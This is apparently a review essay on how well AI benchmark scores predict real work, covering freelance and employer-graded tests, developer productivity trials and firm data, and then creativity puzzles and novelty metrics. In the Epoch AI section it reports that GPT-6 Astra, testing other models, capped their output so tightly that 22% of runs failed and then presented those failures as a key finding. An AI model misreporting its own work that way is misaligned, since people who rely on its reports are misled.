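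Flaws also become harder to find as the work improves. Fable 5's engagement ring looked much better than earlier attempts, and its crudely made prongs, the small claws that hold the stone, were noticeable only up close. An AI judge tuned on older, obviously bad work had few examples of such subtle flaws, which may be one reason it rated the newer models too highly.

OpenAI had a milder version of this problem with GDPval, its test of work tasks from many professions. The Center for AI Safety reports that GDPval's automatic grader agreed with human experts about 5 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with one another. OpenAI does not consider the grader a full substitute for expert judges.

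GDPval also shows how much the choice of work affects the result. In October 2025, when the best agent completed 2.5% of the freelance projects, Mazeika and colleagues described the models in GDPval as near parity with people. They attribute the difference to the tasks. GDPval uses particular kinds of task that many professions share, such as writing, searching the web and administration, while the freelance index requires complete projects, many involving 3D models, video or sound. GDPval is therefore more relevant to a company that mainly needs reports written, and the freelance index to an animation studio.

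### Partial credit and acceptance

The Epoch Automation Reports, which Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) introduced in *We tried to automate Epoch*, test models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly. In the first round, six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart). Each model got about the same background information as a new employee, along with a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

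Epoch AI scored the work against rubrics based on what it expects of employees. The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average. Yet Hong and colleagues say they would have rejected the work on every task, or sent it back for revision, if a person had submitted it.

The two results are compatible because clients usually accept work only if everything important is right. Suppose a client has ten essential requirements, and a model meets each one independently with probability *q*. Its average rubric score is *q*, but the chance that it meets all ten is *q*<sup>10</sup>.

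| Average share of requirements met | Tasks that meet all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model can therefore improve a lot on the rubric while clients still reject nearly all of its work. A later rise in its rubric score from 90% to 95% almost doubles the number of acceptable jobs. This may partly explain why acceptance rates on the freelance projects stayed low for months and then rose fast.

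Real requirements are not independent, because a model that misunderstands a task tends to get several things wrong together. They are also not equally important, and one serious mistake can make the rest of the work worthless. Hong and colleagues describe a small pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra was asked to test other models. It limited their output length so tightly that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A grader using a rubric could reasonably give marks for running the experiment, analysing the data and reporting the result, but anyone who relied on the report would have a false belief about the models' abilities.

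A graphic design task went wrong in a different way. Epoch AI gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style and asked for a graphic. The model crammed in so much information that the chart was hard to read, while Epoch AI's own designer produced a simple one. A chart like this can fail even when each element is fine on its own, and a checklist of things to include may even reward the clutter. Mazeika and colleagues had given up rubrics for much the same reason.

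The 65% is not the share of Epoch AI's work that models can do, partly because of how Epoch AI chose the tasks. It removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. Dropping tasks from a test once models can do them always makes automation look further away than it is, though the remaining tasks are more informative for tracking progress.

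Epoch AI repeated the exercise with newer models in November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models, including the two that lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, met the organisation's standard for employees. Fable 5.2, one of the six, had completed 41.3% of the freelance projects. The two tests differ in the kind of work and in the information provided. Mazeika and colleagues made sure that each brief and its files contained enough to finish the job, while an employee at Epoch AI often has to work out what would make an experiment informative or a chart clear. A model that can complete a fully specified job may still be unable to replace the person who would have specified it.

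### Experts who write the test in advance

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley use experts at an earlier stage. More than 300 experts helped to build Agents' Last Exam, which was released in 2026 and covers more than 50 industries and subjects from audio processing to theoretical physics. Its 960 workflows have verifiable outcomes, so experts apply much of their judgement to the tasks before any model attempts them.

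A model passes a task only with a perfect score. According to the UCLA Faculty Association's *No Grade Inflation at Berkeley for AI* (2026), which quotes a student newspaper, GPT-5.5 led in June with a pass rate of 24%, followed by Fable 5 at 22%. GPT-5.5 scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. In one set-up of the exam, it passed 41.5% of the tasks in the "near-term" group but only 4.5% of those in the hardest group.

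Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* page lists results for newer models on 122 public tasks, with both a pass rate and an average score that includes partial credit:

| Model | Pass rate | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 45.9% | 77.4% |
| Kimi 3.1 Pro | 43.4% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 71.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6% | 73.1% |

Since a pass requires a perfect score, Gemini 4 Carbon must have averaged 58% on the tasks it failed. With ten independent requirements per task, its overall average of 77.4% would mean a pass rate of only about 8%, so its mistakes were evidently concentrated in some of the tasks. Opus 5.5 passed only one more task than GPT-6 Astra and had a lower average score. The pass rates are not directly comparable with June's because the set of tasks has changed.

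The gap can be much larger on other benchmarks. Rox says that on its own benchmark of 36 sales tasks, most leading models scored between 85% and 91% on average but fully completed only about 30% of the tasks. EconoTimes' *Rox's Revenue Bench Finds Leading AI Models Fully Complete Only About 30%* (2026) adds that 10 of the 49 models did not fully complete any. A press release could truthfully quote either number, so readers need to know whether a figure is an average score or the share of tasks fully completed.

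Checks written in advance are more consistent than people and cheaper to repeat. But they can reject a good answer that nobody anticipated, as the tests in SWE-bench can. A person who sees the finished work might recognise that such an answer is good.

### Taste, unfamiliar methods and second drafts

In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, an earlier experiment with three tasks, Anson Ho argued that researchers should grade realistic work subjectively more often, since benchmarks keep running into the same bottlenecks. One objection is that such grades depend on taste. Another organisation might have liked the crowded chart, and another project might have merged the code that a scikit-learn maintainer rejected.

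However, taste is often part of the job. A designer who ignores the client's style has not done what the client asked, and code that breaks a project's conventions slows down later programmers. The objection is stronger when someone generalises from the result. Four maintainers can establish what happens in their three projects, but their verdicts are weaker evidence about programming in general. It would help to have several people judge each piece of work separately, and to publish how often they disagree.

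Human judges are well placed to accept unconventional solutions because they can assess whether the work meets the need rather than whether it matches an expected method, but they may still reject them. The freelance evaluators see the professional's version next to the AI's, so they may treat the professional's choices as requirements. Maintainers may reject an unfamiliar approach because it would be hard to maintain, and they may be right. Neither study measured how often judges reject valid solutions for being unusual. Researchers could measure this by collecting human solutions that are known to work, some conventional and some not, and having judges review them without being told which are which.

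Judging only the first delivery also makes models look less useful than they might be. Suppose a programmer needs 60 minutes to write a change, 15 minutes to review one from a model, and 30 minutes to repair it if it is not good enough. If the programmer accepts a share *a* of the model's changes as they are, the average time per change is

$$15 + (1-a) \times 30$$

minutes. With half the changes accepted, that comes to 30 minutes, which saves half the programmer's time. Even if every change needs repair, the total is 45 minutes, and the model is still worth using. But if repairs take 50 minutes, a model whose work always needs them costs the programmer 5 minutes on every change. An acceptance rate can't distinguish these cases without the time that people spend on checking and repair.

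## Evidence from AI in actual use

Researchers can measure the time people spend checking and repairing AI output by timing them doing their own work with and without AI. METR ran a trial like this in early 2025, and it has shaped much of the later debate. Its result is now out of date because the tools have changed a great deal, but attempts to repeat the trial have exposed problems that affect almost all evidence about AI at work.

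### Developers timed with and without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects, where they had an average of five years' experience. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or prohibit AI. If the developers had chosen, they would probably have used AI on the tasks that suited it, making it impossible to separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the task. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

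Before they started, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they thought it had cut their time by about 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the developers could use AI.

The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. These developers also knew their code so well that an assistant could help them less than usual, so the trial is a poor guide to how AI affects a beginner or someone starting a new program. The gap of about 40 percentage points between measured and perceived time matters more today, because many claims about AI's benefits still come from asking users.

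METR (2026) reports a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools. It covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial.

| Developers | Change in time when they could use AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
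| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the newer intervals include zero. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more by early 2026 than it had a year earlier, but considers these figures very weak evidence of how much. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

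A trial can understate how much time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take two hours each with or without AI, and the tenth takes 20 hours without AI but two with it. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. If the developer keeps the tenth task out of the trial, the trial finds no saving.

Other problems made the data hard to interpret. METR had lowered the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Others ran several AI agents at once and did unrelated work while they waited, so they could not easily say how long each task took.

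As AI becomes more useful, it gets harder to find people who will work without it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids this problem by giving every participant AI and randomly assigning the model. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster. Because they all did the same task, they couldn't hold back the jobs that suit AI best. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

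This pilot can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. It also used a single task with an easily measured result, the kind of work models tend to do best. But researchers could use the same design to check benchmark scores against an independent measure. If two models differ by ten points on a coding test, researchers could test whether people get more done with the higher-scoring model.

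### Self-reported gains

METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and founders, how much AI helped them. The median answer was that they worked three times as fast. When METR asked instead about the *value* of what they produced, the median answer was 1.4 to 2 times as much, depending on the wording.

The two answers differ partly because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. A researcher might use it to build, in an hour, an interactive dashboard that would have taken a week by hand. But if the dashboard hardly matters to the project, that gain in speed adds little value. Employers should care mainly about value, which is also harder for workers to estimate than speed.

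There are good reasons to doubt even the lower figures. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and they may not be typical. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could check the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Its own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. Respondents also recalled that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when AI was slowing down the developers in that trial without their noticing. The two groups were different people answering different questions, but the overlap in timing is a reason for caution about what respondents remembered.

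### From more code to more software

Even a real gain in coding speed need not produce an equal gain in finished work. METR (2026) models this for a researcher who divides a fixed amount of time between coding and everything else:

$$U = \left[\beta g^{\sigma-1} + (1-\beta)\right]^{1/(\sigma-1)}.$$

*U* is the overall gain, *β* is the share of time that went to coding before AI, and *g* is how many times faster coding has become. The last term, *σ*, describes how easily extra code can make up for less of the other work. If *σ* is 0, the researcher needs both in fixed proportions. For someone who used to spend half their time coding, the formula gives these overall gains:

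| Substitution between coding and other work | Coding 3 times as fast | Coding 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| None (*σ* = 0) | 1.5 times | 1.8 times |
| Limited (*σ* = 0.5) | 1.6 times | 2.3 times |
| Easy (*σ* = 2) | 2.0 times | 5.5 times |

In the top row, four hours of coding shrink to 24 minutes but the other four hours remain, so an eight-hour job still takes 4.4 hours. METR doesn't know which value of *σ* fits AI research and tries a range. The choice greatly affects the result once coding becomes very fast.

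The best evidence on AI use inside companies comes from Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*. They used records of about 300 million work events at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026, supplied by Jellyfish, which tracks engineering teams' activity. They compared changes in output at firms that had adopted AI coding tools with changes over the same period at firms that had not yet adopted them.

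After firms adopted coding agents, their engineers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. The number of tasks and whole projects that teams completed rose only slightly, and the rise could have been chance. Chen and Stratton can rule out a rise of more than 12%. They also checked whether teams were completing bigger tasks, which a simple count would miss, and found no sign of it.

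Much of the extra code seems to have stalled in review. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. This fits METR's earlier finding that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass a benchmark's tests.

Firms did not adopt AI at random, so the early adopters may have differed from the others in ways that affected their output. Many engineers at an adopting firm may also have ignored the new tools. That would shrink the measured rise in both code and finished work, so it can't easily explain the large gap between the two.

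Data from CircleCI, which runs automatic checks on software for thousands of teams, support the same conclusion. The technology publisher O'Reilly reports that the volume of these checks rose by 59%, while the median team's activity on its main branch, the official version of its code, fell by 7%. The share of builds that succeeded dropped to 70.8%, the lowest in five years. These figures are weaker evidence than Chen and Stratton's because they have no comparison group and a few very active teams could account for most of the 59% rise.

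AI companies may be getting more out of the tools. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration, according to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the analysts treat the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if they include other companies' models.

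Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. The estimate also relies on benchmark scores to measure progress. It is good evidence that AI helps Anthropic build models that score higher, but benchmarks don't show whether those models are improving equally fast at less well-defined work.

### The origin of the "37% gap"

Companies that sell AI services often quantify the difference between test results and performance in practice. The outsourcing company Firstsource writes in *The benchmark is the demo. Production is the test* that business agents show a 37% gap between laboratory benchmarks and real-world deployment. Kili Technology repeats the figure and attributes it to "aggregated enterprise deployment data", but the figure is not based on any such data.

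Firstsource took the figure from *Beyond Accuracy* (Mehta, 2025), which proposes a way to evaluate business agents on cost, speed and reliability as well as accuracy. Mehta did not measure the gap either, but credits the figure to Amazon Web Services research, cited as "Liu et al.". The cited paper is *Towards Effective GenAI Multi-Agent Collaboration*, by Shu, Das and colleagues (2024), which compares two ways of building an agent.

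In one design, a supervising agent divided the work among specialist agents, while in the other, a single agent had all the tools. Both used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers gave each design 30 handwritten software-development scenarios, with one language model playing the user and another inventing the results of the agents' actions. GPT-4o then judged whether each conversation had met all its requirements. The team of agents succeeded in 27 scenarios (90%) and the single agent in 16 (53%).

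The well-known difference of 37 percentage points is the largest of three. The difference was 30 points on travel planning and 10 on mortgages. Both scores came from the same simulation, and neither design served a real customer, so the figure is not evidence of any gap between laboratory and deployment.

Mehta's main result needs a similar correction. Fifteen specialists rated how ready the agents seemed for deployment, and the proposed score correlated with their ratings more strongly than accuracy did (0.83 against 0.41). The ratings may be useful, but Mehta calls them "production success" in the abstract, and nobody deployed the agents to find out whether the specialists were right.

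### Why useful work lags behind scores

The lag itself is real, at least in software, even if the 37% is not. Several explanations are plausible, and they make different predictions.

One explanation is that benchmarks leave out context and judgement. According to an Epoch AI essay, researchers working on language models in 2016 hardly thought of them as candidates for paid work, so they wrote tests that were simple and cheap to run, and did not expect progress to make those tests obsolete so soon. That history explains the older benchmarks better than the recent ones, whose designers do have paid work in mind.

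But judgement remains difficult to test and to train. In November 2026, METR added more open-ended tasks to its measurements of time horizons. For one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of coding problems because a program checks the answers, but they have no comparable way to check whether a research idea is good.

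An experiment could test whether a model's work falls short because it lacks context or because it lacks judgement. Researchers would give the same model the same tasks twice, once with only the written request and once with everything a long-serving employee knows about the client and the project. If clients accept much more of the work the second time, the model mainly lacked context. Hong's recent trial at Epoch AI hints that models lack judgement, since they fell short of the standard for employees even though the test was meant to supply the background a new employee would get.

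Another explanation is that a model must pass a *reliability threshold* before anyone hands work over to it. Suppose an AI saves a firm $50 each time it gets a task right and costs the firm $950 each time it gets one wrong. With a success rate *p*, handing over the task pays only if

$$50p > 950(1-p),$$

which means *p* must be above 95%. An improvement from 70% to 94% would look spectacular on a benchmark and leave the firm's decision unchanged, while the next two points would reverse it.

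An agent that completes a task once may also fail it on the next attempt. Mehta cites results from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, on which agents built on GPT-4, now an old model, succeeded 60% of the time in one attempt but only 25% of the time in eight attempts in a row. If the chance of success had been 60% on every task, they would have succeeded eight times in a row less than 2% of the time. The agents must therefore have been far more reliable on some tasks than on others. A firm that could identify the reliable tasks might safely hand them over to agents long before the average score looked good enough.

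Firms seem to choose agents with reliability in mind. *Measuring agents in production* (Pan, 2025) examined 86 deployed agents and found that their builders preferred simple, fixed sequences of steps and human evaluation to more autonomous designs. If reliability is what holds firms back, they should adopt the same model much sooner for work where mistakes are easy to catch or undo, and use should jump when the error rate falls below the level firms will accept. A lack of judgement would instead hold models back even on tasks where mistakes do almost no harm.

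*Slow adjustment by firms* is a third possibility. A company may have a capable model but lack the reviewers, procedures or training to benefit from it. Chen and Stratton's results support this, though some of the delay in review may be due to worse code rather than too few reviewers. A company could test which it is by giving extra reviewers to a random half of its teams. If those teams release much more software, review capacity was the constraint, but if the reviewers mostly send the code back, the problem was the model's work. If firms need time to learn, early adopters of a tool should now get more from it than recent adopters.

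Finally, the gains may exist but be *too small to see in national statistics*. If software development makes up 3% of an economy and AI raises its output by 10%, total output rises by 0.3%. Spread over two years, that is about 0.15% a year, which is hard to detect among much larger ups and downs. This could explain why national figures show little, but not why Chen and Stratton found at most a modest increase in output inside the firms that use AI. However, their data end in March 2026, before the release of the strongest current models.

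These explanations also differ in what they imply about the future. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) suggests that models pay a "messiness tax" when they move from benchmarks to real work, and that the tax may be a constant. If a model can handle a clean task of length *T*, it can handle a messy one of length *cT*, where *c* is some fixed fraction. When *T* doubles every *D* months, messy work trails clean work by

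$$D \log_2(1/c)$$

months. With a doubling time of four months, which METR's original time-horizon data showed, a model that can manage only an eighth of the length in real conditions is just 12 months behind. A tax that looks crushing at any one moment would then amount to a year's delay.

This is the blog's guess, and it would be wrong if judgement improves more slowly than coding. Researchers can test it by giving successive models matched pairs of tasks, one tidy and one with the missing files, vague requests and changes of plan that are normal at work. A steady ratio of messy-task to tidy-task performance would suggest that messy conditions reduce performance by a constant proportion. If the ratio keeps falling, benchmark progress will overstate practical progress by more each year.

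## Puzzles and idea-generation tests of creativity

Workers sometimes have to devise their own method because a request is vague or a file is missing. Most benchmarks barely test this ability, because a conventional solution earns full marks. Psychologists have tested it in people since at least the 1930s, and many tests of AI creativity adapt the psychologists' tasks.

### Held by a familiar method

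In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins published an experiment with imaginary water jars. The solver gets three jars of known sizes and has to measure out a target amount. If jars A, B and C hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100, the solver can fill B, then pour off enough to fill A once and C twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100 units in B.

One group practised on a series of problems that all had the solution B − A − 2C, where A, B and C are the sizes of the jars. They then got problems such as measuring 20 units with jars that hold 23, 49 and 3. The practised formula works here, because 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20, but so does 23 − 3. Most people who had practised kept using the long formula, while nearly everyone in a group without practice used the short one.

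Anyone who can work out 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 can also work out 23 − 3, and the unpractised group's results show that the short solution is easy to notice. Practice had made another method come to mind first, and since it gave the right answer, the solvers had no reason to keep looking. A person held by a familiar method misses a solution that he or she is perfectly able to find. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, from a German word that *The Einstellung effect in anagram problem solving* translates as "attitude". A simple measure of it is

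$$F = P(\text{short solution} \mid \text{no practice}) - P(\text{short solution} \mid \text{practice}).$$

Without the unpractised group for comparison, a researcher could not tell whether solvers were stuck in a habit or just found the problem hard.

Habit can persist even when the familiar method fails. With jars of 14, 39 and 8 and a target of 6, the long formula gives 9, but the simple 14 − 8 gives the right answer. In one of Luchins's experiments, 58% of schoolchildren failed a problem of this kind under ordinary conditions. When the experimenters announced a speed test that would affect the children's grades, 97% failed. *Using position rather than color at the traffic light* describes studies in which solvers talked through their thinking and kept starting with the wrong jar even while looking for another solution.

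Researchers can easily make new problems of this type. The long formula, B − A − 2C, and the short one, A − C, must both give the target, so B = 2A + C. For example, if A = 23 and C = 3, then B = 49. Choosing other values, with A larger than C, gives a new problem that a solver is unlikely to have memorised.

In *Mind the Trap*, Greenberg, Reiner and Meiran (2012) used a modern version of the test. They gave people a point for rigidity when they used the long formula although a short one existed, or spent more than a minute on a problem that needed the short one. Some problems also had solutions the researchers had not intended. The researchers excluded people who used one of these on the crucial problems, because those answers did not fit the scoring. This kept the scores comparable but may have removed some of the most flexible participants.

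People can get stuck on an object's usual use in the same way. The psychologist Karl Duncker gave people a candle, some matches and a box of tacks, and asked them to fix the candle to a wall. The solution is to empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle on it. According to *Expectation Violation in Political Decision Making*, people found this extremely difficult, and Duncker attributed this to their seeing the box only as a container. Psychologists call this *functional fixedness*.

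Language models might get stuck for a related reason. A model generates each word based on the words before it, so an early idea can influence everything that follows. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) compares this with the way one idea leads to another in people. It also notes that experts are especially prone to fixation because their knowledge makes their view of a problem more stable. A model trained on millions of conventional solutions could be similarly prone to fixation.

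An early experiment did not settle whether models show mental sets. *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (2025) gave three models mathematics problems with worked examples. The examples improved accuracy but did not change how many steps the models took. The paper concludes that the models showed mental sets, partly because they needed several steps for problems that people can solve in one. But a model may write out several steps because that makes it more accurate. Better evidence would be a model that uses a long method after practice and a short one without it.

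### Puzzles that need an unusual step

Several AI benchmarks build on Duncker's idea. MacGyver, released in 2024, describes everyday problems that call for unusual uses of ordinary objects. In one, someone has to get debris from the bottom of a deep pool with a short skimmer, long tongs, a broken pool noodle and leaky goggles. A solver might use the tongs to hold the skimmer. Answers are free text, so a person or a judging model has to decide whether each plan would work. Unexpected solutions can therefore get credit, as long as the judge understands how the objects behave.

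EscapeBench, also from 2024, puts the model in a simulated escape room, where it has to explore and discover unusual uses for the objects it finds. Scoring requires no judge, because an action either works or doesn't. But only uses that the designers anticipated can work, so a sensible use that they missed would fail.

Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *CreativityBench*, wanted a more precise test than either of these. They built about 14,000 tasks backwards, starting from the answers:

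1. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 described 3,816 household objects, split them into parts, and listed each part's properties and possible uses, both normal and improvised.
2. An automated process picked one use and wrote a situation that called for it. In the paper's illustration, someone has to open a sealed box, and the answer is the tip of a key, which is hard and sharp enough to pry or cut.
3. A language model checked whether any other part of the object would do the job better, and kept objects with a better use out of the scene.
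4. The process added between 3 and 12 other objects.

The model reads a description of every object and must name the right object and the right part. Ten models chose the right object 51% of the time on average, but got both right only 19% of the time. Both rates are far above chance, which is about 14% for the object and 2% for the exact part. The models did worse on rare uses than on common ones.

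Surprisingly, Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open model, ranked first with 25.9%, while GPT-5.2 scored 18.2%. Qian and colleagues infer that general reasoning ability does not translate into creative use of objects.

The scoring may explain much of this, because each task has a single accepted answer. In 48% of the tasks, GPT-5.2 chose a different object from the intended one. A judging model rated the feasibility of these "wrong" answers at an average of 4.30 out of 5, almost the same as the 4.39 it gave GPT-5.2's correct answers. Qwen3-32B's wrong answers averaged only 2.69. If a good share of GPT-5.2's rejected answers would work, it could be better than Qwen3-32B at solving the problems, even though it chooses the intended solution less often.

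There is some evidence to the contrary, since the judge nearly always preferred the intended answer when comparing it with a wrong one. However, the judge also saw notes explaining why the intended answer was better. An inferior solution may also still be valid, since using scissors does open the box.

The human results are another reason for doubt. Ten people with scientific or technical backgrounds tried 100 of the tasks and got both the object and the part right 14.6% of the time, less often than the best model. Qian and colleagues attribute this to the effort of keeping track of so many objects and properties in text. That is plausible, but people may also have found good solutions that didn't count. When they reviewed the intended answers, they rated them 3.58 out of 5 for persuasiveness. The team says it deliberately chose a single answer per task to make measurement clear, but that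 is a serious drawback when testing the ability to find unconventional solutions.

Another version of the test, closer to what Luchins studied, made the model ask for the descriptions one at a time instead of giving it all of them at once. GPT-5.2's score on a sample of tasks fell from 14.2% to 8.3%, and it took only 2.6 turns on average. When it chose the wrong object, it had looked at the right one only 8% of the time. The models seemed to settle on an early guess and stop looking, as the people with the water jars did. But the experiment had no condition that removed the early guess, so it can't distinguish fixation from a general tendency to stop after a few turns.

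### Quiz questions with a hidden connection

*CRESOWLVE* (Ismayilzada, Cuomao and colleagues, 2026) takes its puzzles from "What? Where? When?", a Russian television quiz that began in the 1970s. Teams of six experts have one minute to discuss and answer each question. One question is about a gift that Thomas Jefferson received in Paris, which French craftsmen had made from African materials. All but two of its pieces survive, and the solver has to name the missing two, which somebody may have removed to avoid embarrassing the representative of a young republic.

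The answer is the white and black kings. The African materials suggest ivory and ebony, which suggest a chess set, and a republic had recently got rid of its king. None of these facts is obscure, but the question never mentions chess. One model guessed that the missing pieces were chains and shackles, removed because of Jefferson's connection with slavery.

The researchers started with 3,789 questions. GPT-4o removed those that needed pictures or other materials and those that depended too heavily on Russian language and culture. Three of the researchers then checked the rest, including the English translations. GPT-4o classed 352 of the remaining 2,413 questions as factual and 2,061 as creative. The creative questions became the benchmark.

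The results differ greatly between the two graders. One accepts only answers that match the stored text, ignoring capitalization and punctuation. The other is a model that judges answers using the official explanation and any acceptable alternatives.

| Model and effort setting | Exact match, English | Judging model, English | Judging model, Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 13.4% | 25.0% | 26.1% |
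| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 9.4% | 21.0% | 26.5% |
| GPT-5.4, medium | 17.8% | 53.5% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 51.3% | 76.0% | 85.7% |

GPT-5.4's score under the judging model more than doubled when it reasoned before answering, but most of the improvement did not show up under exact matching. On exact-match scores alone, Gemini 3.1 Pro looks almost three times as good as GPT-5.4, though the gap also reflects different effort settings and possibly differences in how the models phrase answers.

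Ismayilzada and colleagues argue that the difficulty lies in making connections, not in knowing facts. Every model they tested did worse on creative questions than on factual ones from the same game, matched for difficulty. In English, the drop ranged from 6 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 17 for Mistral Large 3. Comparing each model with itself is a sensible way to allow for differences in knowledge. The sorting of the questions is the weak point, since raw agreement on creative or factual was only 77% when two researchers reclassified 50 of them.

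Prior exposure to the questions also affects the scores. The questions and answers have been online for years, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had probably seen some of them. The researchers took 580 questions that the model had answered correctly in Russian but not in English, and showed it each original question among reworded copies. It picked out the original 73% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The rate for the whole benchmark may be lower, because the researchers chose only questions that the model had answered correctly in Russian.

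Translation can also damage a puzzle. One question asks for something in cinema that convinces viewers that a hero is right, and adds that "Barbarossa", the German invasion of the Soviet Union, was also one. The Russian word *plan* means both a plan and a camera shot. The English answer key has "close-up", which doesn't fit Barbarossa. A model worked out the double meaning and answered "plan", but it got no credit, and its mistake was classified as "overthinking". This is a false rejection, and other puzzles that depend on wordplay may have similar problems.

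The team also sketched a way to produce new puzzles with a built-in control. A program takes facts about a person from a public database and writes two versions of a question, one that states the facts plainly and one that hides them behind metaphors. It keeps the question only if a model solves the plain version and fails the other. Of 100 candidates, 7 survived. Solving the plain version shows that the model can recall the facts, which is a better check than unrelated factual questions. But a failure on the other version could mean the metaphors were too vague for anyone to work out, so people would still have to solve these puzzles before researchers could use them as a test.

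Each question in the original game was answered correctly by at least one team of experts, so the questions are solvable. But this doesn't give a human score to compare with a model's 76%, because no single team answered them all.

### Lists of ideas

A puzzle tests whether the solver can find a connection that somebody else has already made. Psychologists developed another kind of test to see how many ideas a person can produce. J. P. Guilford distinguished *convergent thinking*, which works towards one good answer, from *divergent thinking*, which produces many. In Guilford's Alternate Uses Task, people list unusual uses for an ordinary object such as a shoe or a brick. Ellis Paul Torrance's tests score answers of this kind on four qualities:

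- *Fluency* is the number of ideas.
- *Flexibility* is the number of different kinds of idea.
- *Originality* is how unusual the ideas are.
- *Elaboration* is how much detail they contain.

Suppose someone lists five uses for bricks: building a wall, building a chimney, building a barbecue, holding a door open and making red pigment. The uses fall into three kinds, and the pigment is probably the most original.

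Two of the four scores depend on the number and length of answers, so they make little sense for a language model. Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* that anyone can change both through the model's settings. Listing 40 uses for a brick is difficult for a person, but a model can produce 400 on request. Researchers have concentrated on originality and flexibility, which remain meaningful. NoveltyBench, released in 2025, tests whether models' answers are as varied as people's.

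### Three ways to score novelty

Nobody can read millions of ideas, so researchers usually use a program to identify the new ones. Most programs measure the distance between texts, calculate how rare an answer is in a reference collection, or prompt another model to judge whether an idea is new.

*Distance between texts.* A program turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, which it can treat as an arrow. Texts with similar meanings should point in similar directions. The distance between answers *x* and *y* is

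$$d = 1 - \cos(x, y),$$

where the cosine is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. With made-up embeddings of (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the cosine is 0.6 and the distance is 0.4.

An answer that is very different from the others may be original or may just be irrelevant. If a test asks for uses for a brick, "calculate a tax bill" is very different from "build a wall", but it is irrelevant because a brick can't be used that way.

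Tan and colleagues group answers by meaning instead. Their program asks a model for ten possible next steps in solving a problem and puts two steps in the same group if each implies the other. It then calculates the *semantic entropy*,

$$H = -\sum_i P_i \log P_i,$$

where *P<sub>i</sub>* is the probability of group *i*. If all ten steps express the same idea, *H* is 0. If they are equally probable and fall into groups of eight, one and one, *H* is 0.64. Five groups of two give 1.61. Ten rewordings of one idea therefore earn nothing, which is an advantage over measures that count different words.

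On 50 MacGyver problems, people compared the range of ideas from three models. Semantic entropy matched their choices somewhat better than embedding distance did, with agreement of 0.56 against 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Other researchers invented semantic entropy to detect hallucination. When a model can't answer a factual question correctly, its answers tend to vary from one attempt to the next, which also produces high entropy. Entropy alone therefore can't distinguish a range of good ideas from guesses, so Tan and colleagues use separate judging models to check whether the final solution is feasible, safe and effective.

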